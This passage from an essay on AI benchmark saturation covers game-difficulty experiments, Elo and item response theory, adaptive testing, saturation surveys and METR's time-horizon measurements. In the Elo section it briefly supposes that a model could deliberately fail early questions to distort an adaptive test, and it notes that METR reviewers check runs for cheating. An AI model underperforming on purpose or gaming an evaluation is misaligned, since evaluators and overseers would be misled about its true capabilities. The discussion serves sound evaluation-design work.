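If these records carry over to benchmarks, generating new questions should stop models from reciting old answers but will not ensure that the questions keep testing anything new. A generator with 20 patterns may produce trillions of questions, and a model that has learned the 20 patterns can answer nearly all of them. The number of possible questions is therefore a poor guide to how long the test will last. Evaluators could plot the questions on measures such as topic and number of steps, but two questions that look unrelated may need the same trick, so evaluators also need to check whether different models fail different questions.

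Making tasks larger should help a benchmark distinguish strong models for longer, because added steps can expose small differences in reliability. Suppose one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 99.9%, and a single error ruins the result. They succeed about 90% and 99% of the time on a ten-step task, and about 0.7% and 61% of the time on a 500-step task.

But a longer task may not test a new ability, just as a Greater Rift monster with more health does not require a new tactic. A model might fail because it ran out of tokens, much as a player runs out of time. It might also find a general method, such as writing a program that solves mazes of any practical size, which would saturate the test at all those sizes at once. Evaluators should check what kinds of errors appear as tasks grow.

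Random tasks also need rules about retries. If one developer reports its best result from 100 generated tests and another reports its result from the first, the two results aren't comparable. The same is true of two players who tried different numbers of rifts to find a favorable one. Giving every model the same new seeds avoids this problem, provided nobody sees the seeds in advance. The raid records are also a reason to repeat each test, since even Liquid needed 23 attempts to beat a boss it had already killed.

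If a test adjusts its difficulty to each model, the evaluator should report the difficulty the model reached as well as its success rate. Otherwise a much better model could score the same 73% as its predecessor. The difficulty scale also has to stay the same between versions of the test, or come with a conversion like the one for Mythic+ levels.

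## Experiments: matching the challenge to the player

Oblivion's enemies gain levels by a fixed rule, however well the player is doing. Other games adjust their difficulty to each player's performance, or match players with human opponents of similar skill. Game companies have tested both methods in randomised experiments, which are better evidence than designers' recollections because similar players face different conditions at the same time. But the companies tested their own customers, and mainly measured whether people kept playing.

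### Dynamic difficulty

In dynamic difficulty adjustment, the game repeatedly measures how a player is doing, compares the result with a target and changes some setting to close the gap. In the shooter Left 4 Dead, for example, a program changes the number of enemies according to signs of stress in the player. *AI-Enabled Serious Games* (2026) notes that designers aimed such systems at engagement and satisfaction, not lasting skill.

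Electronic Arts went further and calculated which difficulty would keep people playing longest. *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (Xue and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. It represents a player's progress as a graph, with a probability for each move from one state to the next, and adjusts those probabilities to maximise the player's time in the game. The company can do this without designing new levels. One of its patents describes a way to change a level's difficulty by choosing a different random seed, according to Patent Arcade's summary, *U.S. Patent no. 10,286,323*.

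A simple calculation shows why the best difficulty for this purpose lies between very easy and very hard. Suppose a game has 100 levels and a player has a 1% chance of quitting after each loss. A player who wins every round finishes after 100 rounds. At a 40% win rate, the player plays about 129 rounds on average, and at 10%, about 111.

Electronic Arts used the system in several games and saw engagement rise by up to 9%, with a neutral effect on revenue. Since 9% is an upper figure, the typical gain was probably smaller.

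*Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2025) reports much fuller results from a later experiment, which a mobile game company ran on about 330,000 players of a puzzle game similar to Candy Crush. All of them had passed level 20 but had recently played fewer than 20 rounds in a week. The company gave easier boards, on which matching colours were more likely to appear together, to about 42% of the players, chosen at random. The less these players had played in the past week, the easier their boards were.

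| Outcome | Usual difficulty | Easier boards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rounds won on the first day | 36.8% | 50.9% |
| Rounds played on the first day | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| Players who returned the next day | 29.5% | 32.2% |
| Players who returned within 14 days | 74.3% | 76.3% |

After a month, players with easier boards had played about ten more rounds each, and the company's overall engagement measure was up by roughly 20%. These players bought less help per round but played so much more that their total spending rose.

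The trial only made the game easier, and only for players who seemed likely to quit. It therefore shows that lowering the difficulty can keep such players, but not that matching difficulty to skill is best for everyone. It also shows that adjusting the difficulty can make a player's level a misleading measure of skill. Players with easier boards reached level 44 on average, while the others reached level 42. The company had assigned players to the two groups at random, so the difference came from the boards rather than from greater skill.

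### Matching players with each other

When people play against each other, most of the difficulty comes from their opponents, so a studio can adjust it by choosing who plays whom. Activision's *The Role of Skill in Matchmaking* (2024) reports an experiment in the online shooter Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III. In early 2024, the company loosened skill matching for half its North American players, so that they met opponents from a wider range of skill, and kept the usual rules for the rest. According to Video Games Chronicle's *Removing skill-based matchmaking leads to a drop in players, Activision study suggests* (2024), Activision did not tell the players, so their expectations could not have influenced the result.

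After a month, Activision divided players into ten equal groups by skill. With looser matching, fewer players in every group returned within 14 days, except in the top 10%, where more returned. Players in 80% of the skill range quit more matches partway through, and only the top 10% quit meaningfully fewer. One-sided matches became more common for everyone. The weakest 20% to 30% of players got fewer kills per minute, and the top 10% got more.

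The direction of these effects is convincing, partly because they reversed when Activision tightened the matching. Ninety percent of players then quit less often, but the most skilled had a worse time, and the company did not adopt the change. The size of the effects is less clear. Activision shows it in bar charts without stating the numbers, does not say how many people took part, and concedes that the fall in returning players "may appear small". Friends from the two halves could also play together, which probably made the measured difference smaller than the true one.

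Activision expects the loss of players to compound. If weaker players leave, the next weakest become the worst in the game and leave in turn, until only experts remain. In *Call of Duty Matchmaking Intel* (2024), Activision also argues that a separate playlist without skill matching would probably attract only highly skilled players. A month-long test cannot confirm these forecasts.

An even match is not always the best way to keep people playing. INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* describes a model in which players react to their recent results, and argues that losing half of their matches drives some of them away. Activision points out that about 3% of players will lose five even matches in a row by chance. A studio might therefore give someone an easy win after a losing streak. An evaluator has no such reason to avoid even matches,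 since they reveal the most about ability.

### Elo ratings

To find equal opponents, a game needs an estimate of each player's skill. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess player, devised the best-known system for chess. It predicts player A's expected score against player B from their ratings, R_A and R_B:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the game, A's rating changes according to how far the actual score S_A (1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw, 0 for a loss) differed from the prediction:

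new R_A = R_A + K(S_A − E_A)

The constant K sets how quickly ratings change. Suppose A has a rating of 1500, B has 1700 and K is 20. A's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^0.5), or about 0.24. If A wins, A gains 20 × (1 − 0.24), or about 15 points, and B loses the same number. If A loses, A drops only about five points and B gains the same number. Call of Duty uses its own formula, but it also adjusts ratings more after surprising results.

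The prediction has the same form as the two-parameter formula from item response theory, with the opponent's rating in place of the item's difficulty. A gap of about 174 rating points corresponds to one unit of ability on an item with a discrimination of 1. Playing an equally rated opponent is therefore like answering an item whose difficulty matches the test-taker's ability.

Unlike a raid boss, a human opponent also learns. If two chess players study equally hard for ten years, each remains a difficult opponent for the other, even though the rules and pieces stay the same. Combat between players, one of the remedies on Koster's list, can therefore stay challenging for a long time without new content. It works less well at the very top. A player rated 400 points above everyone else has an expected score of 91% in every game, and the studio has no harder opponent to offer.

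### Why a rating is relative

Elo's prediction depends only on the difference between two ratings, so adding 300 points to everyone's rating would change no predictions. For the same reason, ratings do not show improvement that everyone shares. If A and B both become 300 points stronger, A still has an expected score of 0.24, so the results match the predictions on average and neither rating tends to move.

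Measuring the change requires a player whose skill stays the same. Suppose ten players all have a rating of 1500. Nine improve by the equivalent of 100 points, while the tenth is a chess program that never changes. Because each game transfers points from one player to the other, the average stays at 1500. The nine settle at about 1510 and the program at 1410. The 100-point gap is correct, but about 90 points of it appear as a decline in the program, which has not changed. If the organisers instead fix the program's rating at 1500, the other nine rise to 1600. The program then links the earlier and later ratings, as shared items link two tests.

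Ratings can also shift when the player population changes. Activision defines skill relative to other players, and warns that simple rating systems can inflate, deflate or collapse when many new players arrive. If weaker players leave, someone in the top 10% can become average without playing any worse. The same caution applies to arenas where AI models compete.

Players may also lose on purpose to get easier opponents. Activision rejected the kill-to-death ratio as a measure of skill partly because players could lower it by killing themselves. A model that deliberately failed its early questions could similarly distort the results of an adaptive test.

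### Adaptive testing

The questions in a test don't improve as opponents do, but an evaluator can choose which ones each model gets. Computerised adaptive testing, which several medical and nursing licensing exams use, works as follows:

1. An evaluator starts with a bank of items whose difficulty and discrimination are already known.
2. The program begins with a rough estimate of the test-taker's ability and picks the unused item that gives the most information at that level.
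3. It updates the estimate after the answer. A correct answer usually leads to a harder item, and a wrong one to an easier item.
4. It stops when the standard error is small enough or the budget runs out.

Two models may answer different items and both get about half right, so each model's score is its estimated ability rather than its percentage of correct answers.

Hofmann and colleagues applied this method, which they call Fluid Benchmarking, to six language models, using between 61 and 94 versions of each model saved during training. They compared it with two simpler methods that both chose items at random. One reported the share of correct answers, and the other estimated ability with item response theory. The table shows the results with 50 items per benchmark. The ranking error is how many places off a model's predicted rank was on a second benchmark of the same ability, and the fluctuation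 is how much scores jumped up and down during training.

| Method | Ranking error | Fluctuation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random items, share correct | 15.2 | 19.1 |
| Random items, estimated ability | 11.1 | 15.7 |
| Adaptive items, estimated ability | 8.8 | 6.5 |

The scoring produced most of the improvement in ranking, and choosing which items to use produced most of the improvement in stability. With 500 items the ranking errors were much closer together, at 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3, because a large random sample includes plenty of informative items anyway.

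Adaptive selection also avoided faulty questions. A random set of 100 MMLU items contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set. Strong models are often marked wrong on mislabelled items, so these items have low discrimination and the program rarely picks them.

The method also delayed saturation. During the last 30% of one model's training, its accuracy on HellaSwag fluctuated around the same high level, while its estimated ability kept rising. The benchmark still contained useful information about the model, but averaging in many easy items had hidden it.

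### How much testing it saves

Later experiments have extended the method to medicine, safety and written answers. In *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), Zheng, Jiang and colleagues tested 38 models on a secret bank of 2,815 questions from a Chinese medical exam. More than 40,000 medical students had already answered questions from the bank, and their results determined each question's difficulty rating. The adaptive test used 37 questions on average and took about eight minutes instead of nearly seven hours. Its ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full bank.

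Most of that saving came from accepting less precision. In the simulations, an adaptive test needed 58 questions to reach a standard error of about 0.32, while a random selection needed 89. Random selection alone thus removed 97% of the bank, and adaptive selection removed about a third of what was left. Zheng and colleagues report that the short and full tests ranked all 38 models in the same order. This is hard to believe, since the adaptive estimates were typically off by about 0.15 and some models were only 0.01 apart.

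Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested adaptive selection on six safety benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. Using groups of ten models that were excluded when estimating item difficulties, they looked for the smallest number of items that gave a rank correlation of at least 0.90 with the full benchmark.

| Benchmark | Items in full | Items used | Correlation, adaptive | Correlation, random |
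| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Adaptive selection helped on four of the six benchmarks. It did no better than random selection on HarmBench and worse on SafetyBench, where random selection passed 0.90 with about 556 items. Adaptive selection tends to help most when a few items are much more discriminating than the rest, but this did not fully explain the differences.

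A ranking can also reach a correlation of 0.90 without correctly identifying the best model. If first place swapped with second, third with fourth, and so on through all ten models, the correlation would still be 0.94.

The ability scale can make scores near the ceiling look further apart. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models gave safe answers more than 95% of the time, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. This is less of a gain than it seems, because the raw scores already showed large differences. On 1,000 items, a safety score of 0.957 means 43 unsafe answers and a score of 0.999 means one, which is a far larger gap than chance would produce. Models with one and two unsafe answers would still be hard to tell apart after any rescaling.

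*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to tasks scored on a continuous scale, such as summaries and translations. The program ranks several models at once and concentrates its questions on pairs whose order is still uncertain. With 2% of the usual items, it reached a rank correlation of 0.75 with the full results, against 0.62 for the same number of items chosen at random. (These are Kendall correlations, which are usually lower than the measure in the table above.) The program's confident judgments about which of two models was better were right 99% of the time. But it called 51% of pairs ties, while only 26% were too close to separate on the full tests.

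The savings also leave out the work of estimating item difficulties. Balkır and colleagues estimate that their method's savings make up for this work after about 70 model evaluations. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out that a new benchmark may have no difficulty estimates, and that some safety work needs complete coverage. A short adaptive test could miss a rare but dangerous failure. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) warns that the chosen items may no longer represent the whole benchmark.

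Using a few items heavily also creates a risk that developers will train for them. Balkır and colleagues note this risk for items that a program predictably favours, and Fluid Benchmarking gives every model the same first item. An evaluator might accept slightly less informative items to spread use across more of them.

### When the hardest item is too easy

An adaptive test can only choose from the questions in its bank. The medical test appears to have been close to this limit. Its questions ranged in difficulty from −1.11 to 1.44, with most near 0, while OpenAI's o1 had an estimated ability of 2.25 on the full bank. The program needed 73 questions to measure o1, compared with 23 for some weaker models. With enough hard questions, an adaptive test would have brought o1's success rate down towards 50%. Instead, o1 got 90% right, almost exactly its score on the full bank.

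A stronger model would make the problem much worse. If every question in the bank had a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, measuring a model at ability 6 with a standard error of 0.3 would take about 4,500 questions, far more than the bank contains. Adding many questions three units harder would only postpone the problem until models had gained another three units of ability.

The difficulty estimates can also fail to rank the hardest items. Hofmann and colleagues explain that if none of the models used to estimate difficulty could solve certain items, those items all get the same maximum difficulty. A new, stronger model will quickly reach them, and the program will have no basis for choosing which to ask first. The researchers recommend regularly updating the estimates with results from newer models. This puts the hardest existing items in order, but once the best models solve all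 of them, someone has to write harder ones.

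## Benchmark records: how fast tests saturate and what harder replacements gain

The faster a benchmark stops separating models, the sooner someone has to write harder questions. Akhtar and colleagues did the widest survey of how quickly this happens, covering 60 text-based benchmarks. They selected benchmarks that appeared in at least five of 61 documents in which major developers reported their models' results, then added others that researchers often cite or that filled gaps in the sample. The benchmarks were between one month and nine and a half years old.

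### An index of saturation

The survey's index compares the best score on a benchmark, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅, in four steps:

1. Estimate the standard error of each score s as SE(s) = √(s(1 − s) / n^α), where n is the number of questions and α is 0.5 by default.
2. Combine the two errors into the standard error of the gap, SE_gap = √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²).
3. Divide the gap by its error: R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_gap.
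4. Calculate the index as S = exp(−R²).

The index is 1 if the top five models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between their scores grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is 0.7 or above, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors.

Suppose a benchmark has 2,500 questions, and its best and fifth-best scores are 95% and 93%. At the default setting, the formula counts the questions as only 50, the square root of 2,500. The standard error of the gap is then 4.7 percentage points, R is 0.42, and the index is high, at about 0.84, so the two scores look almost tied. If every question counts in full (α = 1), the standard error is 0.67 points, R is 3.0, and the index is about 0.0001, so the scores look clearly different.

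Akhtar and colleagues discounted the number of questions because their benchmarks had anywhere from a few dozen to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have looked hardly saturated. The discount is a practical choice, not an estimate of the real noise. Counting every question in full is right if the questions are independent and chance is the only source of error. But scores on public leaderboards also vary with prompts, tools and budgets, so the right discount is probably somewhere between none and theirs.

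At the default setting, 29 of the 60 benchmarks are highly saturated, including 14 with an index of at least 0.9. This count depends heavily on α. The survey sorts benchmarks into five grades of saturation, and only 11 of the 60 stay in the same grade when α changes from 0.5 to 1. The ranking of the benchmarks changes much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The survey is therefore better evidence for how benchmarks rank by saturation than for how many are saturated.

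The index also ignores the ceiling, so some of the 29 benchmarks may be stagnated rather than saturated.

### Which safeguards help

Akhtar and colleagues also tested several features that people expect to delay saturation.

| Feature | Benchmarks compared | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private test questions | 4 private, 56 public | No detectable difference |
| Open-ended answers | 31 open-ended, 28 closed | No detectable difference |
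| Questions not built from templates | 46 without templates, 14 with | No significant difference (p = 0.10) |
| Several languages | 16 multilingual, 44 English-only | Multilingual ones are less saturated, but also younger |

The result for private tests is the weakest, because the sample included only four of them. Even if none of the four had been saturated, such a split would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Akhtar and colleagues say on their conference slides that private test sets have "no protective effect", but four benchmarks are too few to support that claim.

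Keeping a test private should still do little to delay saturation, because a model good enough to answer the questions will answer them whether or not it has seen them. A private test should saturate later than a public one only to the extent that leaked answers were raising the public scores.

Larger tests had lower saturation, and the survey treats size as one of the two most consistent predictors. Part of this link comes from the formula, which includes the number of questions. With top scores of 95% and 93%, the index at the default setting is 0.97 for a test of 100 questions and 0.33 for one of 100,000. The link still has some meaning, because a larger sample makes small gaps easier to detect. But size would appear to help in this analysis even if large and small benchmarks had the same scores.

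Age was the other consistent predictor. Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. This simple trend was not statistically significant. Age mattered more clearly in a regression that included all the features, but that regression used the same index.

The survey compares different benchmarks at one time instead of following each one as it ages, so it can't show how long a typical benchmark lasts. It may also understate the effect of age, since developers had probably stopped reporting some of the useless old benchmarks. For someone planning a new benchmark, the 43% is more informative than the trend, because it means many benchmarks saturate within two years.

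Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. But the categories differed in age, and experts may simply write harder questions.

### Harder exams

Benchmark makers usually respond to saturation with a harder test, as Blizzard responded to stronger characters with harder raids. An early example is GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks that researchers at New York University and elsewhere released in 2018. Models passed the estimated human score within about a year. The researchers replaced GLUE with the harder SuperGLUE in 2019, and models passed the estimated human score on that test by early 2021.

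Humanity's Last Exam started out much harder. Its makers tried each proposed question on leading models and rejected any the models could answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., January 2025) reports a best score of 8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. Tools account for some of that increase, as Grok 4's results with and without web search showed.

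Scores on FrontierMath rose even further. The best models solved under 2% of its problems when Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024. By September 2026 the best models solved 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Some of the gain may come from Epoch AI's corrections to the problems in June 2026, since correct answers are marked wrong when the answer key is wrong.

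These figures allow a rough estimate of how long each test stays in its most useful range. If the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer rises steadily between the first and last scores, FrontierMath would have taken about 15 months to go from 10% to 90%, and Humanity's Last Exam would take about 28 months. Real progress comes in jumps, and two tests are too few to generalise from, but the estimate suggests that even a very hard exam can lose most of its value within two or three years.

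At their latest scores, the two tests differ in how well they can still separate the best models. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, so a model scoring 74% is clearly better than one about 2.5 points lower. On a test of 300 problems, a model at 94% needs a lead of about four points to be clearly better, and only six points remain above it. The highest achievable score on Humanity's Last Exam may also be below 100%, and its makers have since released a refined version, HLE-Diamond.

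A low starting score doesn't guarantee that a benchmark will last long. Todd was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, yet he had predicted a score of only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. A maintainer who had used that forecast would have expected the test to stay useful for years.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a scale that extends as far as people can supply harder tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take people. It does not measure how long the model works, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

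METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where that doesn't work, it uses an estimate.
2. Each model attempts each task six times, and a program scores most of the results. Reviewers check for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to human time.
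4. The time at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's horizon.

For a task that takes people t minutes, the curve gives the chance of success p as follows:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α depends on the model's ability (and is unrelated to the α in the saturation index), and β sets how much each doubling of human time lowers the odds. The chance is 50% when log₂ t = α / β. If α is 3.6 and β is 0.6, the horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. The same model would have a 35% chance on a task of 128 minutes and an 80% chance on one of about 13 minutes. This is essentially the two-parameter formula from item response theory, with the logarithm of human time in place of the item's difficulty.

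*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that AI models' time horizon, the length of the tasks they can complete, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The tasks came mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. At that rate, models saturate a test suite with a fixed maximum task length on a fairly predictable schedule.

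### Adding longer tasks

The first version of the suite had 170 tasks, including 14 that would take people at least eight hours. In early 2026, METR released version 1.1, with 228 tasks, including 31 that take at least that long. METR kept 155 of the original tasks but changed the definitions or human completion times of 53 of them.

To compare the new suite with the old one, METR ran 14 models on it that already had scores on the old suite. METR also switched to new testing software, so it ran five models on the old tasks under both systems and found that the software had a fairly small effect. Blizzard made this kind of side-by-side comparison only after players complained about its second squish.

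The new tasks still raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. They also shortened the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two versions of the test measure slightly different things. Most of the new estimates fell within the old error bars.

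Version 1.1 at first measured strong models more precisely. Under version 1.0, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimated horizon, and version 1.1's longer tasks reduced this to 2.3 times. The improvement did not last long. The table lists models in order of release, and the figures for the last model come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
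| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.0 | 0.5–1.8 | 3.3 |
| o3 | 2.0 | 1.2–3.4 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 2.0–8.0 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.8–12.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 | 5.3–66 | 12 |

If the horizon doubles every 131 days, the interval around Opus 4.6's estimated horizon covers about 16 months of progress, but Anthropic released the model only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The interval is so wide because few tasks were left that the model often failed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software tasks of more than eight hours in the suite. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. The curve's crossing point so depended on a handful of tasks, and the human completion times for most of them were estimates. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 long tasks.

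In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because the test suite had an upper limit even though the scale did not.

### Can tasks keep getting longer?

If the horizon doubles every 131 days, a suite with tasks long enough to measure horizons ten times as long will last about 14 months more, because a tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it would last almost two years more.

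Cotra doubts that task length will mean the same thing as tasks get longer. Someone debugging a single error has to keep the whole problem in mind, so splitting an hour of that work among several people rarely helps. A month-long software project is much easier to divide, and most projects that take years are collections of shorter jobs. If a model can do 80-hour tasks reliably, several copies might complete much larger projects by dividing them up. Longer tasks would then test planning and record-keeping more than the ability to handle a single hard problem.

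Cotra expects dividing long projects into shorter tasks to work only in part, since dividing a six-month project cleanly could itself take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, so that time spent working in parallel would count only once. METR already excludes the most obvious case by treating a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times.

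Cotra also had trouble predicting when the suite would saturate. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at year's end was 24 hours. By early March, Cotra expected more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

### The November 2026 version

METR published its next version in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the work as evidence about whether AI is speeding up AI research, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The suite now includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report.

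Progress remained exponential on tasks whose results a program can check, but the models were weaker on tasks that require judgment. For example, they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments and had difficulty designing new AI evaluations. OpenAI reported the same week that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite.

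The new, longer checkable tasks raise the test's maximum on roughly the old scale, while the new judgment tasks test a different ability, in which models are less advanced. Adding judgment tasks is more like adding gliders to Guild Wars 2 than raising its level cap. It makes the suite more informative, but a single time horizon can't summarise both kinds of task well. METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on tasks that are hard to check to remain difficult to establish.

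METR had already needed other evidence for some of the strongest models. In September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks. It based this mainly on one task, a version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and on information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit the published summary. Even if well founded, such a judgment is harder for outsiders to compare with earlier results than a score on a common suite.

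### Does human time measure difficulty for AI?

METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line in the formula with a flexible curve that can level off but never fall, and estimated each task's difficulty from the models' successes and failures.

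One analysis found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of the time people take. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore represents much less progress than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

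On all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian tried, the flexible curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than a version of METR's method did. Most of the improvement was for models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The methods almost agree for the strongest models, where the shortage of long tasks is a bigger problem than the shape of the curve.

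Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also calculated a general ability score for each model without converting it to minutes, and after rescaling, these scores followed METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of the models' relative ability, even where its conversion to human time is wrong.

A model's repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same result, which also limits precision. If the attempts were independent, a model would succeed every time or fail every time on about 60% of tasks, but the actual figure was 83%. Repeating a task therefore adds much less information than running a new one, so a benchmark's maintainer can't make up for a shortage of long tasks by repeating the existing ones.

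The roughly straight relationship may not hold for tasks longer than those in the old suite, which took at most about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian recommend checking it again whenever a suite grows. Human time can also be a poor predictor of success in other fields, as it was on video-understanding tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) calculated horizons on a well-known collection of mathematical programming problems. It describes these horizons as summaries of one benchmark rather than universal properties of a model.

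The human times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's results without treating those times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. At a doubling time of 131 days, that factor equals about five months of progress.

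The trend itself could be distorted if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, because those tasks would look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this. Apart from this possible error, the results suggest that the growth rate is more trustworthy than any claim that a particular model can do tasks of a given length.

### Are short-lived benchmarks worth the cost?

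Epoch AI thinks benchmarks are useful despite their short lifetimes, partly because, as Greg Burnham argues, a saturated test still shows something that models can do. METR's results support this. The interval for Opus 4.6 was too wide to rank the model against a slightly stronger one, but its lower limit of 5.3 hours was still high enough to distinguish it from a model like o3. Akhtar and colleagues also regard saturation as good news if the test is valid and the models have truly mastered the task. A test that can no longer rank the best models can therefore still establish a minimum for their ability, which may be enough for a safety decision that depends on whether models have passed some threshold.

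Epoch AI also argues that harder benchmarks can be worth their higher cost, because knowing what more capable models can do is worth more. Timing people on the tasks shows how much costs might rise. METR's tasks typically had about four human attempts each. At $100 an hour, four attempts would cost $6,400 for a 16-hour task and $64,000 for a 160-hour task. Thirty of the longer tasks would cost about $1.9 million, which is a lot for a nonprofit but little compared with what the leading developers spend on training.

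Extra money does less to shorten the time needed. Someone working 40 hours a week needs about 19 weeks for a 750-hour task, which is about how long the horizon took to double under version 1.1. Hiring more people lets separate attempts run at once, but it doesn't make a single attempt faster unless they divide the task, which changes what it measures. To measure human times for tasks this long, a maintainer would have to start timing people well before models can do the tasks, or else rely on estimates and accept less certainty about the scale.

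## Re-analysis of old tests: finer scores, other measures and common scales

Longer tasks are slow and expensive to make, so it is worth checking first whether the old ones contain unused information. Evaluators have looked for it by scoring the same runs more finely, measuring something besides accuracy, and putting many tests on one scale.

### Two faults of pass/fail scoring

Most tests of AI agents (models that work through a task step by step with software tools) score each run only as a pass or a fail. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) re-scored published runs from eight agent benchmarks and found that pass/fail scoring loses information in two ways.

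A pass-or-fail mark for each task is too coarse to rank similar agents. On SWE-bench Verified, the top ten agents in September 2026 were within 3.6 points of each other, and no two differed by a statistically significant amount. Two years earlier, the top ten had spanned 19.2 points. Marking errors were also larger than the gaps between neighbours on the leaderboard, which were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points. Stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's accepted fixes. Correcting these errors reversed 8 of 18 neighbouring pairs, about as many as deleting the same share of passes at random would reverse. The order of neighbours was therefore mostly noise, although the correction shrank the group tied for first place from 23 agents to five.

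The other fault of pass/fail scoring is that a run that far exceeds the reference, such as a human's result, gets the same credit as one that barely reaches it. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests that score the quality of each solution. Its official scores divide the top ten models into three tiers, or groups that the test can distinguish. When Dong and colleagues instead counted a run as a pass if it at least matched the median human contestant, all ten models fell into one tier, although nearly half of all runs in the data had beaten that contestant.

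Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's score split the best of the newer models into two tiers, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on every contest. A mark chosen to separate those older models left the newer ones tied, as item response theory would predict.

### A score with room above the reference

Dong and colleagues propose giving credit for how good a valid result is:

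score = min(3, max(0, log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)))

J is the measured result, such as a running time. J_base is a weak baseline's result, and J_ref is a strong reference result, often an expert's. An invalid run scores 0. Suppose the baseline program takes 100 seconds and the expert's takes 25.

| Agent's running time | Pass/fail at the expert's level | Finer score |
| --- | --- | --- |
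| 100 seconds | Fail | 0 |
| 50 seconds | Fail | 0.5 |
| 25 seconds | Pass | 1 |
| 6.25 seconds | Pass | 2 |
| 1.56 seconds | Pass | 3 |
| 0.4 seconds | Pass | 3 |

Each fourfold gain in speed adds one point, up to the limit of three. The logarithm follows from requiring that the score not depend on the unit of measurement and that successive improvements add up, so that doubling the speed twice earns twice as much as doubling it once. A simple proportional score is less consistent, since it would give the 6.25-second program 1.25 points if it counted time saved but five if it counted speed.

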